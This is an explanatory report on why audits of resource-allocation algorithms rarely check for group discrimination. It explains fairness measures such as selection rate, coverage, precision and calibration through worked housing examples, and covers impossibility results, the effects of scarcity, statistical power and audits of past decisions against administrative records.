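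Some of these choices were well reasoned. A modeller in a justice ministry left race out of a reoffending model, even though race was highly predictive and a foreign academic had asked why the team didn't use it. The modeller pointed out that the data recorded convictions rather than offences. If the courts convict some groups more readily, a model could reproduce that pattern as if it were a difference in behaviour.

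Other variables can still stand in for race. To find out whether they do, an agency has to compare results by race, so it must hold that data somewhere even if the model never uses it. Veale and colleagues note that many fairness tools assume developers have access to the characteristics that agencies avoid. A team can therefore believe that it has dealt with discrimination while making it harder to detect. One police contractor built a model with and without sensitive variables to show the client how much predictive power they added, but that comparison does not show how the model treats each group.

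Missing data explain why studies don't check for discrimination by ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation better than they explain why studies don't check at all. Hospitals normally record age and sex. Healthcare staff told Andrus and colleagues in interviews that they generally had no problem getting demographic data, because clinicians often need them for treatment. Most of the papers Esnaashari and colleagues reviewed are about healthcare, so many of those studies could probably have compared men with women or older with younger patients. In the Dutch review, Altamirano and colleagues also found that many studies had collected social and demographic data, or broken some figures down by sex, without testing whether the model's errors differed between groups. Analysts can also estimate disparities without complete group data, though less reliably.

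### Too little training and time

In the Dutch survey, 51% of respondents said their organisation had no training on fairness, and only two reported regular training. Respondents learned about the subject mostly from journal articles and colleagues, while 37% did not keep up with it. 45% said they understood algorithmic fairness "minimally" or "not at all".

Training may make a difference. Structured training was rare outside hospitals, and hospital staff were among those who reported paying the most attention to diversity in their data. But only 20 respondents worked in hospitals, and Altamirano and colleagues considered the groups too small for statistical tests. Hospitals may also differ from universities in other ways, such as closer contact with patients.

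Poor training is a better explanation for the lack of formal metrics than for the lack of simple comparisons. Anyone who can build a scheduling model can calculate average waits for men and women separately. Training may still matter because it prompts people to ask whether the waits differ.

Interviews inside two governments suggest that lack of time is one reason the checks are rare. For the doctoral thesis *Investigating algorithmic bias mitigation in the public sector*, Beresford (2023) interviewed data practitioners at DWP, the UK welfare department, and people involved in Aurora AI, a recommender system run by Finland's finance ministry, and ran workshops on DWP's organisational culture. Practitioners were often under pressure to produce results quickly, and Beresford concluded that this may lead them to put technical deliverables ahead of slower thinking about bias. Beresford also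 found that civil servants build on policies that ministers have already settled, so a modeller who suspects that a policy itself disadvantages a group may have little power to change it.

Performance targets have a similar effect in companies. Some of Andrus and colleagues' interviewees had to show that bias work would improve a key performance indicator, such as sales or usage, or the company might drop it. In a police force that Veale and colleagues studied, the head of predictive policing found it hard to discuss equity with officers, who focused on where they could catch someone.

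A similar claim about academic research is that accuracy helps a paper get published but fairness does not. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Altamirano and colleagues argue that incentives favour accuracy and quick output, but they did not ask about publication or promotion in their survey. Esnaashari and colleagues found that papers which reported standard measures of predictive performance averaged between 82% and 89% on them. These figures show what authors choose to report, and perhaps what they think reviewers want. To find out what journals reward, someone would have to compare how often journals accept similar papers with and without a bias check, or at least ask authors and editors.

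### A bad result can be costly

Several of Andrus and colleagues' interviewees feared that their company would be in a worse legal position if it found a disparity and had no plan to fix it. One manager described lawyers weighing the benefits of testing against the risk that the results would leak or come up in a lawsuit. Where the law was unclear, it often seemed safer not to collect the data.

Some US public agency staff interviewed by Kawakami and colleagues had a similar worry. They feared that the output of a tool meant for frontline workers could be used in court as evidence for or against their agency. They also had little contact with legal experts when they built or bought such tools, which made the risk harder to judge. Their concern was about the tools in general rather than bias checks, but a written finding of bias would presumably help an opponent even more.

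Fear of bad publicity can make people less open, but public scrutiny can also push companies to act. Veale and colleagues chose not to record their interviews partly because fear of negative media coverage might stop people from speaking frankly. A consultant told Andrus and colleagues that companies reach a "tipping point" once the public is watching, after which they can no longer do nothing. Several interviewees said that their companies began collecting some demographic data at that stage. If this pattern is common, organisations will tend to check a system after a scandal, when many people have already been affected.

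Fear of what a bias check would find is therefore a good explanation for why so few are published on systems in use. It explains less about academic proposals, because an algorithm that was never deployed has harmed nobody who could sue. Researchers who depend on a hospital or agency for data might hesitate to embarrass it, but none of these studies tested whether they do.

### Problem framing, competing measures and separate fields

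Esnaashari and colleagues classed 76% of the papers they reviewed as "human-oriented", meaning that the goal was something like shorter waits or better survival, so most researchers were thinking about people, at least in total. Others posed allocation as a problem about beds and minutes, which may be another reason they didn't think about groups of people. For example, one model for a hospital in Wuhan minimised the number of beds needed while keeping the average wait below a limit.

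The use of totals and averages may matter more. Most of the papers optimised a total or an average, which can improve while one group does worse. These papers may also lack a convenient place for a bias check. A team that predicts survival must test its predictions against past records and can split the errors by group at the same time. But Esnaashari and colleagues point out that a model which only minimises waiting time needs no such test.

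Framing probably makes scheduling researchers less likely to think of checking for bias, but it cannot explain why checks are rare across such different kinds of research. If framing were the main cause, prediction studies should check far more often, since they deal with individual patients and already measure errors. In the health reviews, they check only slightly more often, if at all.

Disagreement over how to measure fairness is a weaker explanation still, because researchers can report each group's waiting time or error rate without deciding which measure is right. Some measures conflict with one another, so researchers might still hesitate to call a system fair. Among the Dutch respondents, 29% defined fairness as equal treatment, 27% in terms of protected attributes and 19% in terms of outcomes. 58% said that their projects defined it minimally or not at all.

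The last explanation is that fairness researchers and allocation modellers publish in different places and don't read each other's work. Veale and colleagues wrote in 2018 that researchers were building fairness tools largely in isolation from the people who would use them, and that a specialised workshop had become the field's main meeting place. Esnaashari and colleagues also found little contact, but between areas of allocation such as healthcare and homelessness. Neither team analysed who cites whom, which would test the explanation directly. In the Dutch survey, 47% of respondents said they followed fairness through journal articles, so the literature reaches some people who build models.

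### What the reporting guidelines ask for

Journals could make checks for discrimination more common by requiring them. In health research, editors and reviewers often rely on checklists of what a paper should contain. The main checklist for studies that develop or test a clinical prediction model is TRIPOD+AI, which was published in April 2024 to replace a 2015 version. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) cites growing attention to fairness as one reason for the update. It defines fair models as those that do not discriminate on the basis of attributes such as age, race, sex or socioeconomic status.

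The checklist's 27 items include describing any steps taken to make the model fair and reporting its performance for important subgroups. The checklist is guidance on reporting, so authors who took no steps to address fairness can satisfy that item by saying so. Even that would help readers, who often can't tell whether a team found no disparity or did not check for one.

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a companion tool for judging the quality of prediction studies. It has 34 questions, 16 about developing a model and 18 about evaluating one, according to *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, a review that used the tool. The "bias" in its name mostly means flaws that make a study's results unreliable, such as an unsuitable sample. However, the new version adds criteria for algorithmic bias and for how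 well the data represent the population, according to *Machine learning-based mortality risk prediction models*, a review of research on kidney injury in sepsis.

Altamirano and colleagues criticise both documents for giving only high-level advice on subgroups, without specifying how to evaluate fairness. A research team could follow the advice by comparing two age groups and never look at ethnicity.

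It is also unclear how strictly journals enforce the guidelines. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* offers a scoring system for comparing how completely papers in different fields follow the checklist, but it appeared only in December 2025. There seems to be no published count of how many papers meet the fairness items, or how often editors send back those that don't. PROBAST+AI is also hard to apply to older research. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* used the earlier version because many of the studies it reviewed came out before the new one and left out details needed to apply it, so a poor rating would have reflected missing information more than proven flaws.

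These two guidelines cover only part of the research on allocation. Collins and colleagues list eight reporting guidelines for health studies that use machine learning, on subjects from medical imaging to cost-effectiveness, and none is specifically for allocating scarce places or appointments. A paper on scheduling operating rooms or assigning homeless people to housing may fall outside all eight. The two guidelines also can't explain the low count for 2020 to 2023, because both came later.

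### Whether publication delay explains the gap

A less troubling possibility is that researchers now check for discrimination more often, but their studies have not yet been published. Some delay is certain, because data access, ethical approval, modelling and peer review can take years for a health study. TRIPOD+AI took five years from its announcement to publication. Some papers in Esnaashari and colleagues' sample must have been started before the Dutch government fell, and a few perhaps before Eubanks's book.

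If delay were the main cause, checks should become more common in later papers. The reviews show no clear rise overall, although there is some evidence of one in palliative care. Altamirano and colleagues repeated their search in February 2025, almost nine years after the COMPAS analysis, and again found fairness practices largely absent. With only 14 newer papers, they could have missed a modest improvement, but they would probably have seen a general change in habits.

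The survey, which asked about current work, provides a second test. Ten of the 73 respondents used fairness metrics, compared with none of the 35 published studies. If the underlying rates were the same, a gap at least this large in that direction would arise by chance about 2% of the time. Some of the gap could therefore reflect recent use of these metrics that has not yet been published. It could also come from who answered the survey, from respondents overstating their use, or from comparing researchers with papers. Even if publication delay explained the whole gap, about six in seven respondents still did not use fairness metrics in 2025.

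The 2016 interviews are also evidence against a long delay in awareness. Within months of the COMPAS analysis, many of the public-sector modellers who spoke to Veale and colleagues had already thought about discrimination and were keeping sensitive variables out of their models. Their usual response was to control the inputs rather than compare the results. Comparing results by age or sex also doesn't require a new study design, so researchers who already have the data can add a comparison shortly before submission or when a reviewer asks. Delay may explain some of the missing checks in papers from 2020 to 2023, but it is unlikely to explain most of them.

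## The measures of disparity and why they disagree

Researchers who compare groups still have to choose which measure of disparity to use, because the measures can conflict. The conflicts mostly follow from arithmetic, so an auditor can predict them from a few counts.

### Five measures and a worked example

An auditor calculates each measure separately for every group. In the formulas below, a person is "in need" if selecting them would be correct. For housing, this means they need a home, and for a fraud review, it means they made a fraudulent claim.

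| Measure | Formula within one group | For a good such as housing | For a burden such as a fraud review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | selected ÷ applicants | How many applicants get a home? | How many claimants face a review? |
| Coverage | selected and in need ÷ in need | How many people who need a home get one? | How many frauds do the reviews reach? |
| Precision | selected and in need ÷ selected | How many of the people housed needed it? | How many of the people reviewed had committed fraud? |
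| False positive rate | selected and not in need ÷ not in need | How many people who would have coped get a home? | How many honest claimants face a review? |
| Calibration | in need with score *s* ÷ everyone with score *s* | Does a score mean the same level of need in each group? | Does a score mean the same chance of fraud in each group? |

Calibration describes the scores, while the other four measures describe who was selected. The auditor compares groups by subtracting one group's rate from another's, which gives the absolute gap, or by dividing one by the other, which gives the relative likelihood.

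Suppose an agency has 200 homes for 1,000 applicants. Group A has 600 applicants, 150 of them in need. Group B has 400, 200 of them in need. Its algorithm picks 120 people from A, including 90 in need, and 80 from B, including 72 in need.

| | Group A | Group B | B ÷ A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need rate | 25% | 50% | 2.00 |
| Selection rate | 20% | 20% | 1.00 |
| Coverage | 60% | 36% | 0.60 |
| Precision | 75% | 90% | 1.20 |
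| False positive rate | 6.7% | 4.0% | 0.60 |

The agency could truthfully report that one in five applicants from each group got a home, but a person in need had a 60% chance of getting one in group A and a 36% chance in group B.

If the 200 places were fraud reviews, group A would have the stronger complaint. In A, 6.7% of honest claimants would face a review, compared with 4% in B, and honest people would make up a quarter of those reviewed in A, compared with a tenth in B.

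Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse because both depend on the people the system selects wrongly. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) uses prisons to explain the difference. Low precision means a large share of the people in jail are innocent, while a high false positive rate means a large share of innocent people are in jail. A country with few prisoners could have low precision without a high false positive rate.

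Coverage depends on three of the other quantities:

coverage = selection rate × precision ÷ need rate

Selection rate times precision gives the share of all applicants who are both selected and in need. Dividing that by the share in need gives coverage. For group A this is 0.20 × 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 0.60, and for group B it is 0.20 × 0.90 ÷ 0.50 = 0.36. Group B's share in need is twice group A's, but its precision is only 1.2 times as high, so with equal selection rates its coverage is 0.6 times group A's.

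Under the formula, equalising both selection and coverage here would require precision in B to be twice that in A. Since precision cannot exceed 100%, precision in A could be at most 50%, so the agency would have to give at least half of A's homes to people who did not need them.

### A perfect system that fails the four-fifths rule

Now suppose that the agency can identify need without error. It still has only 200 homes for the 350 people in need, so it allocates the homes by lot. Everyone in need has a 57.1% chance of getting a home, whichever group they belong to. On average about 86 homes go to group A and 114 to group B, which makes the selection rates 14.3% and 28.6%. Group A's relative likelihood of selection is 0.50.

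That fails the four-fifths rule by a wide margin. The rule comes from US federal guidelines on hiring, which *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) reproduces. Enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate for any racial, ethnic or sex group that is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. An employer can then defend the procedure by showing that it is job-related.

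Researchers have since adopted the rule as a general convention, as *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) notes. Auditors often add an upper limit of 1.25, which is the same test with the groups swapped. They also apply the rule to other measures. In one demonstration of *Aequitas* (2018), a free toolkit for bias audits, its developers used the 0.8 threshold for error rates.

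The rule may soon lose some of its official standing in hiring. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has proposed rescinding the guidelines and sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that the federal agenda projected a final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. According to the EEOC's summary, the change would not affect how other agencies use the guidelines.

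For a burden, the result can depend on whether the auditor compares the groups' rates of receiving it or of avoiding it. If an agency reviews 2% of one group and 1% of another, the first group's relative likelihood of being reviewed is 2.0, far outside the limits. Its relative likelihood of not being reviewed is 98% ÷ 99%, or 0.99, which is well within them.

The agency with perfect information could pass the test by housing 120 people in need from A and 80 from B. It would then house 80% of the people in need in A and 40% of those in B. Equal selection rates are therefore a poor goal for a needs-based service when groups really differ in need.

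Equal selection makes more sense when the measure of need is in doubt. If the records understate need in one group, the system's apparent coverage and precision will be wrong too, but selection rates don't depend on those records. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, also considers equal selection well suited to employment and admissions, where law or policy may call for it.

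### What the impossibility results rule out

The best-known conflict between measures came out of the dispute over the COMPAS reoffending score. ProPublica's complaint was about false positive rates, which were nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white ones. The company replied that the score had equal precision for both groups. Chouldechova showed that both could be right, using an equation that follows from the definitions:

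false positive rate = [need rate ÷ (1 − need rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × coverage

If precision and coverage are the same in two groups, their false positive rates must be proportional to each group's odds of being in need. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With equal precision and coverage, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have had to be about 1.6 times as high as the rate for white defendants.

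The housing example can show the same conflict if we add some detail about the scores. Suppose the algorithm sorts each group into two levels of estimated need, and that its estimates are correct on average:

| | Higher score | Lower score |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 120 people, 75% in need | 480 people, 12.5% in need |
| Group B | 80 people, 90% in need | 320 people, 40% in need |

Selecting the 200 people with the highest scores gives the original result. The agency could instead move 34 homes from A to B. Coverage would then be about 43% in both groups and precision 75% in both. But the selection rate would be 14.3% in A and 28.6% in B, and the false positive rate would be 4.8% in A and 14.3% in B. The false positive rate would be three times as high in B because the odds of being in need are 1 to 3 in A and 1 to 1 in B. The number of people in need who get a home would also fall from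 162 to 150.

When the algorithm allocates a good, that difference in false positive rates does little injustice to group B, since it means that more of its members got a home they could have managed without. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) makes a similar point about a version of COMPAS in which a high score brings a benefit. Equalising false positive rates there would mean raising the threshold for Black defendants and helping fewer of them. When the algorithm allocates a burden, honest people in group B would face three times the risk of a review, so the conflict is much harder to dismiss.

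Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about scores, before anyone chooses a cutoff. They considered three conditions:

- Among people with a given score, the share in need equals that score in each group. A score of 70%, for instance, means that 70% are in need.
- People in need have the same average score in each group.
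- People not in need have the same average score in each group.

All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal need rates or prediction is perfect. Let *x* be the average score of people in need, *y* the average score of people not in need, and *p* a group's need rate. The first condition makes the group's overall average score equal to *p*, so *p* = *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*. If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups but *p* is not, the equation must hold for two different values of *p*, which is possible only when *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, meaning that prediction is perfect.

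The scores in the housing example meet the first condition. Among people not in need, the average score is 17% in group A and 42% in group B. Among people in need, it is 50% in A and 58% in B. B's applicants in need get fewer of the homes despite their higher average, because most of them score 40%, which is too low to be selected. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) also gives an example of a well-calibrated score that can produce an unfair ranking.

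Kent and colleagues noted that when resources are scarce, the order of the list matters more than the exact scores. The order stays the same if a model overstates everyone's need in the same way. But if it overstates need in only one group, members of that group move up the list, so calibration between groups still matters for rationing.

### How much the results matter in practice

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if the three conditions nearly hold, prediction must be nearly perfect or need rates nearly equal. The larger the gap people will tolerate, the looser this requirement becomes. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue that practitioners seldom need exact equality and may accept a difference of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points. Using algebra and experiments on five real datasets, they found that many possible models come close to equal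 precision, false positive rates and false negative rates (the share of people in need whom a system misses) at once, even when need rates differ moderately. This was sometimes easier when there were fewer places to allocate.

This result is useful because it shows that auditors need not pick one measure and give up on the rest, but it depends on measuring gaps by subtraction. In the housing example with equal coverage and precision, the false positive rates differ by 9.5 points, which is within a 10-point tolerance, although one rate is three times the other. With 20 homes instead of 200, the difference would shrink to about one point, but the ratio would still be three. Scarcity may therefore seem to help partly because all the rates are close to zero.

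Later work has extended the impossibility results. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), for example, covers every finite checklist of fairness criteria rather than one particular combination. Auditors therefore can't produce a complete test of fairness by adding more criteria.

### When an agency offers several kinds of help

The measures so far assume that a person either gets a place or does not, but homelessness agencies often choose between services. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues, 2022) studied 3,375 households in one metropolitan area that had received transitional housing for up to two years, a rented home for six months, or a shelter bed for a month or two. An earlier study had used a statistical model to estimate each household's chance of returning to homelessness services within two years under each option.

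Mashiat and colleagues compared two measures of how well a group did. "Improvement" is how much better off a household is than under its worst option, and "regret" is how much worse off it is than under its best. For any household, the two add up to the difference between its best and worst options. If that difference is larger on average in one group, the agency cannot equalise both improvement and regret between the groups.

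The distance averaged 7 percentage points for households without children and 4 points for households with children. Under caseworkers' actual assignments, households without children improved by 1.3 points more than households with children but fell 1.6 points further short of their best option. An auditor could therefore report that the system favoured either group, depending on the measure used. The comparison between Black and white men reversed in the same way.

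This conflict would remain even if the agency knew exactly how every household would respond, unlike the one over COMPAS, which comes from prediction errors. Mashiat and colleagues also proved, for a simplified case, that comparing a household's result with its worst option as a ratio can conflict with comparing them as a difference. The size of the gaps in the homelessness data is less certain, since nobody observes how a household would have done in the services it did not receive.

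An agency can choose between improvement and regret by deciding what it owes people. Improvement fits an agency that wants to share out the benefit it creates, while regret fits one that promises each household the most suitable help.

### How scarcity changes absolute and relative gaps

Disparities can also grow simply because there are fewer places. Moon and Guha compare two rules that treat everyone within a category alike. Under strict ranking, an agency serves everyone in the top category before anyone in the next, and draws lots in the category where places run out. Under weighted allocation, each category gets a fixed share of the places.

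Take a town with 500 long-term residents and 500 newcomers on its housing list, ranked by years of waiting. The top category has 49 residents and 1 newcomer, the middle one has 100 and 50, and the bottom one has 351 and 449. Under strict ranking, the chances of getting a home depend on supply as follows:

| Homes available | Residents housed | Newcomers housed | Absolute gap | Relative likelihood |
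|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 56% | 44% | 12 points | 1.3 |
| 200 | 30% | 10% | 20 points | 2.9 |
| 50 | 9.8% | 0.2% | 10 points | 49 |
| 10 | 1.96% | 0.04% | 2 points | 49 |

As homes become scarcer, the absolute gap rises and then falls, while the relative gap grows. Moon and Guha write that the relative gap can become arbitrarily large, but their algebra implies that this happens only if one group is absent, or nearly absent, from the top category. Once only that category gets homes, the ratio stays at the value implied by the category's make-up, in this case 49. If the top category held 50 residents and no newcomers, the ratio would rise towards infinity as supply fell to 50 homes, and below that no newcomer would get one.

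In real data the effect can be modest. In Moon and Guha's example of a city that houses families first, enough housing for 5% of the shelter population would reach 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of other people. The gap is about one percentage point, but refugees' chance of being housed is 26% higher.

Moon and Guha suggest that officials may find the absolute gap acceptable, while a person waiting for a home notices the relative gap, or ratio. The absolute gap is the better guide to total harm because the number of people affected depends on it. The ratio better shows when a rule nearly shuts a group out.

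Ratios are also unstable when rates are low. In one of Moon and Guha's examples, two groups have chances of 40% and 1%. Adding one point to each leaves the absolute gap at 39 points but cuts the ratio from 40 to about 20. *OxonFair* (2024), the paper for another fairness toolkit, also notes that as selection rates approach zero, differences vanish and ratios become erratic. Auditors can avoid most of the confusion by reporting the difference, the ratio and the number of people in each group.

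Weighted allocation keeps the relative gap steady as supply falls, at least until some category has more places than people. In the shelter example, reserving 70% of homes for families and 30% for single adults cut the refugees' advantage from 26% to 13%. Weighted allocation also leaves some people in the top category without a place. If the town with 50 homes gave 20% of them to the top category, 30% to the middle and 50% to the bottom, the ratio between residents and newcomers would fall from 49 to 1.6, but only 10 of the 50 people who had waited longest would get a home.

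Scarcity also magnifies the effect of differences in how much an agency knows about each group. In *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026) compare groups whose predicted risks are more or less spread out. Good records let a model identify some people at very high risk, while poor records lead it to score nearly everyone close to the average. In their simulation, when there were places for 1% of the population, most went to the group with the wider spread.

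Requiring equal coverage would correct this, but the agency might then reach far fewer people in need overall. When people in need are hard to identify, an agency has to select many others from their group to reach them. Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that the total number of people in need reached can fall by an arbitrarily large factor. In extreme cases, nearly all the places would go to a group the agency knows almost nothing about.

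They propose comparing each group's result with what was achievable. In the original housing example, giving all 200 homes to group A would have reached 100 people in need, and giving them all to group B would have reached 120. The agency reached 90 in A and 72 in B, which is 90% and 60% of what was possible. B still does worse, but the measure no longer counts people in need whom the agency could not have reached however it divided the homes. However, an agency could use poor records as an excuse, because collecting less information about a group lowers what is achievable for it.

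### When success rates mislead

Group B's higher precision in the example, 90% against 75%, might suggest that the agency demanded stronger evidence of need from B. Researchers call this kind of comparison the outcome test, which the economist Gary Becker proposed in 1957. If a bank's Black borrowers repay more often than its white borrowers, the bank may be lending only to exceptionally reliable Black applicants. The inference is reversed for a burden such as a police search. If searches of one group find contraband less often, officers may be searching its members on weaker suspicion.

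But the agency in the example applied one standard to everyone. With the scores given earlier, any common cutoff between 40% and 75% selects exactly those 200 people. Precision is higher in B because its selected members are further above the cutoff.

With different scores, the agency could have applied a double standard and still produced the same counts. Suppose that 80 of the people rejected from group B had an 80% chance of being in need and the other 240 had a 27% chance. The agency would have turned down people from B who were more likely to be in need than the people it accepted from A. Selection rate, coverage and precision would be unchanged.

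*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives a hypothetical example of police searches. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. If officers search everyone whose chance is above 10%, they will find contraband in 75% of their searches of white drivers and 50% of their searches of Black drivers. The outcome test would suggest bias against Black drivers, even though the officers used the same threshold for both groups. The test is based on the average success rate across everyone searched, whereas setting a lower threshold for one group affects people near the threshold.

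To get around this, Simoiu and colleagues built a statistical model that estimates the thresholds themselves. They applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina and found that the outcome test gave misleading results in practice. But the model's estimates depend on the assumed shape of the risk distributions, as Gaebler and Goel (2024) point out in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*.

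Gaebler and Goel's simpler remedy combines the outcome test with a comparison of selection rates. If one group is approved for loans less often than another and its borrowers repay more often, Gaebler and Goel conclude that the group faced a higher bar. They prove that this conclusion is correct as long as one group's share of applicants rises or falls steadily with the estimated chance of repayment. Data from lending, law schools and criminal justice roughly met that condition. Applied to 2.8 million police stops in California, the test indicated widespread discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic people.

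The combined test would not find discrimination in the housing example, because selection rates are equal. The test can fail when risk is much more spread out in one group than the other. Simoiu and colleagues had already constructed such a case, in which both comparisons suggest bias against the group that faces the more lenient standard. This is a serious limitation for allocation, because the unequal records Bachmat and Livni Navon describe produce this kind of difference in spread.

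An auditor with access to an algorithm's scores can often look up the cutoff directly instead of using these tests. This shows whether the agency used one cutoff for everyone, but a single cutoff holds everyone to the same standard of need only if a score means the same thing in each group. Outsiders who see only the results, and auditors of human decisions, have to rely on indirect tests.

### How many people a comparison needs

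Chance alone will produce some difference between groups. The number of people that an auditor needs in each group to detect a real one is roughly:

people per group = 7.85 × 2*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ gap²

Here *p* is the average of the two groups' rates. The figure 7.85 comes from two common choices, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a gap that exists (80% power). The formula above rearranges the one that *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing clinical risk models, uses for the smallest detectable gap.

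An auditor needs about 1,450 people per group to distinguish selection rates of 20% and 16%, which are at the four-fifths limit. Distinguishing 20% from 18% takes about 6,000 per group, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number needed.

Few audits have groups that large. The KAISEN study divided its test data into 78 patient groups, with a median size of 308. One group, uninsured Black patients, had only 30. With 308 people in each of two groups, an auditor would detect the difference between 20% and 16% only about a quarter of the time. Test sets in higher education are also small. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025) notes that they rarely exceed 2,000 students. It recommends checking power before concluding that a model is unbiased, and pooling data from several institutions if necessary.

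The sample also depends on the measure. Selection rates use all applicants, coverage uses only people in need, and precision uses only people selected. In the housing example, coverage and the false positive rate both have a relative likelihood of 0.60. The coverage gap is far too large to be chance, but the gap in false positive rates is based on 30 people in one group and 8 in the other. A gap that size would arise by chance nearly one time in five.

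*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) shows that some groups are too small for any result to count as evidence of discrimination against them. If an agency selects 20% of applicants at random, a group of 13 has a 5.5% chance of having no members selected, so even complete exclusion would not meet the usual 5% standard of evidence. At a selection rate of 5%, the group would need at least 59 members for complete exclusion to meet that standard. People who belong to two minorities at once are therefore the hardest to protect with statistics, and an auditor may have to review their cases individually.

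Small samples are a particular problem for pass-or-fail tests. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) ran the same models under different numerical settings and checked whether gaps between groups stayed within 5 points. In 17 cases the margin of error included the 5-point limit, and 6 of those verdicts changed with the settings. None of the 43 clearer verdicts changed. An agency should therefore publish the margin of error beside any verdict, or readers may take a narrow pass as proof of equal treatment.

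### One measure or several

The best argument for a single measure is that it gives an agency a definite standard to meet. With several measures, an agency can usually find one that makes its results look good. The agency in the housing example could publish its selection rates and leave out coverage. Naming one measure before anyone sees the results prevents this, and also makes it easier to track progress and to say when a gap requires action.

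Coverage is the strongest candidate when help is scarce. *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2020) argues for it on the grounds that when a programme can reach only some of the people in need, they should have an equal chance of being reached whatever their group. Coverage also shows disparity more clearly than related measures when capacity is very small. If a programme reaches 4% of people in need in one group and 2% in another, the coverage ratio is two, but the shares missed are 96% and 98%, which look almost the same.

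*Predictive Fairness to Reduce Misdemeanor Recidivism Through Social Service Interventions* (2020) rejects another alternative, the share of unselected people who are in need. In a small programme, this share is nearly the same as the group's need rate, no matter whom the agency selects.

For burdens, the *Aequitas* developers recommend measuring wrongful selection with precision and the false positive rate. British officials use related comparisons when they test welfare fraud models. But the false positive rate can mislead because it depends on who else is in the pool. If 300 more people from group A applied for housing, none in need and none selected, A's false positive rate would fall from 6.7% to 4%, the same as B's, even though the agency treated the original applicants no differently. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) raises this objection to judging bail decisions by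 false positive rates.

The main argument against using a single measure is that it hides conflicts between measures. A report that gave only selection rates, or only precision, would not reveal that people in need in group B had a much lower chance of getting a home. Choosing a measure also means assuming an answer to who should come first. Coverage suits a service that puts the greatest need first. Das describes a rival principle of helping those who gain most. Under that principle, an auditor would have to count the people who would benefit from a home, who may not be the people in greatest need.

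Agencies sometimes go further and force a model to satisfy a measure, but requiring several at once can make the model less accurate. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) tested a standard method that requires both coverage and false positive rates to be equal across groups. When there were places for about a quarter of people, the method reached about a quarter of those in need, no better than a lottery. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024), however, compared six datasets and found that the loss of precision from a fairness rule could be negligible or very high, depending on how many people the system selected. In four of the six, the loss was highest when places were scarcest.

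Reporting several measures has no such drawback. For each group, an agency needs to publish only the numbers of applicants, people in need, people selected, and people both selected and in need. Anyone can then calculate selection rates, coverage, precision and false positive rates, and check how much of each gap could be due to chance. The agency can still name one measure in advance as the standard it intends to meet, and explain why that measure suits the service. Checking calibration requires the same counts at each score level, and publishing those for small groups could identify people.

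## Audits of past decisions using administrative records

To calculate coverage or precision, an auditor has to know who was in need. Agencies often have this information because hospitals, courts and welfare offices record what happens to people after a decision. An audit of past decisions compares those records with the scores people received at the time.

### How a records audit works

The basic design has five steps:

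1. Obtain the score, the decision, the later outcomes and the group data for everyone the system scored, including people it turned down.
2. Choose a measure of need other than the model's target variable. A model that accurately predicts a poor target will pass any test against that target.
3. Compare need between groups at the same score. If Black patients with a given score are sicker than white patients with that score, the score understates Black patients' need.
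4. Repeat the comparison at the cutoff, where a slightly different score would change who gets help.
5. Compare the scores with what staff decided, since staff may override them.

### A health score that predicted cost

Many US health systems run care management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra help such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients, and government agencies use similar ones. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited one of these algorithms using a large academic hospital's records on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of the risk score and asked doctors to consider those above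 the 55th.

The team measured need mainly by counting each patient's active chronic conditions. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, anaemia, kidney failure and high blood pressure.

The algorithm did not use race. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year, and did so about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a model that predicts cost accurately will understate how ill Black patients are. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the cost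 gap, including poor transport, competing demands from work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients.

Researchers call this wrong-target problem "label bias". An auditor who had checked the scores only against costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

### Where the figure of 46.5% comes from

The paper's best-known result is that correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes this increase as the effect of training the model on illness instead of cost, which is an easy misreading. Its broader argument, that audits should examine who chose a system's target and why, doesn't depend on the figure.

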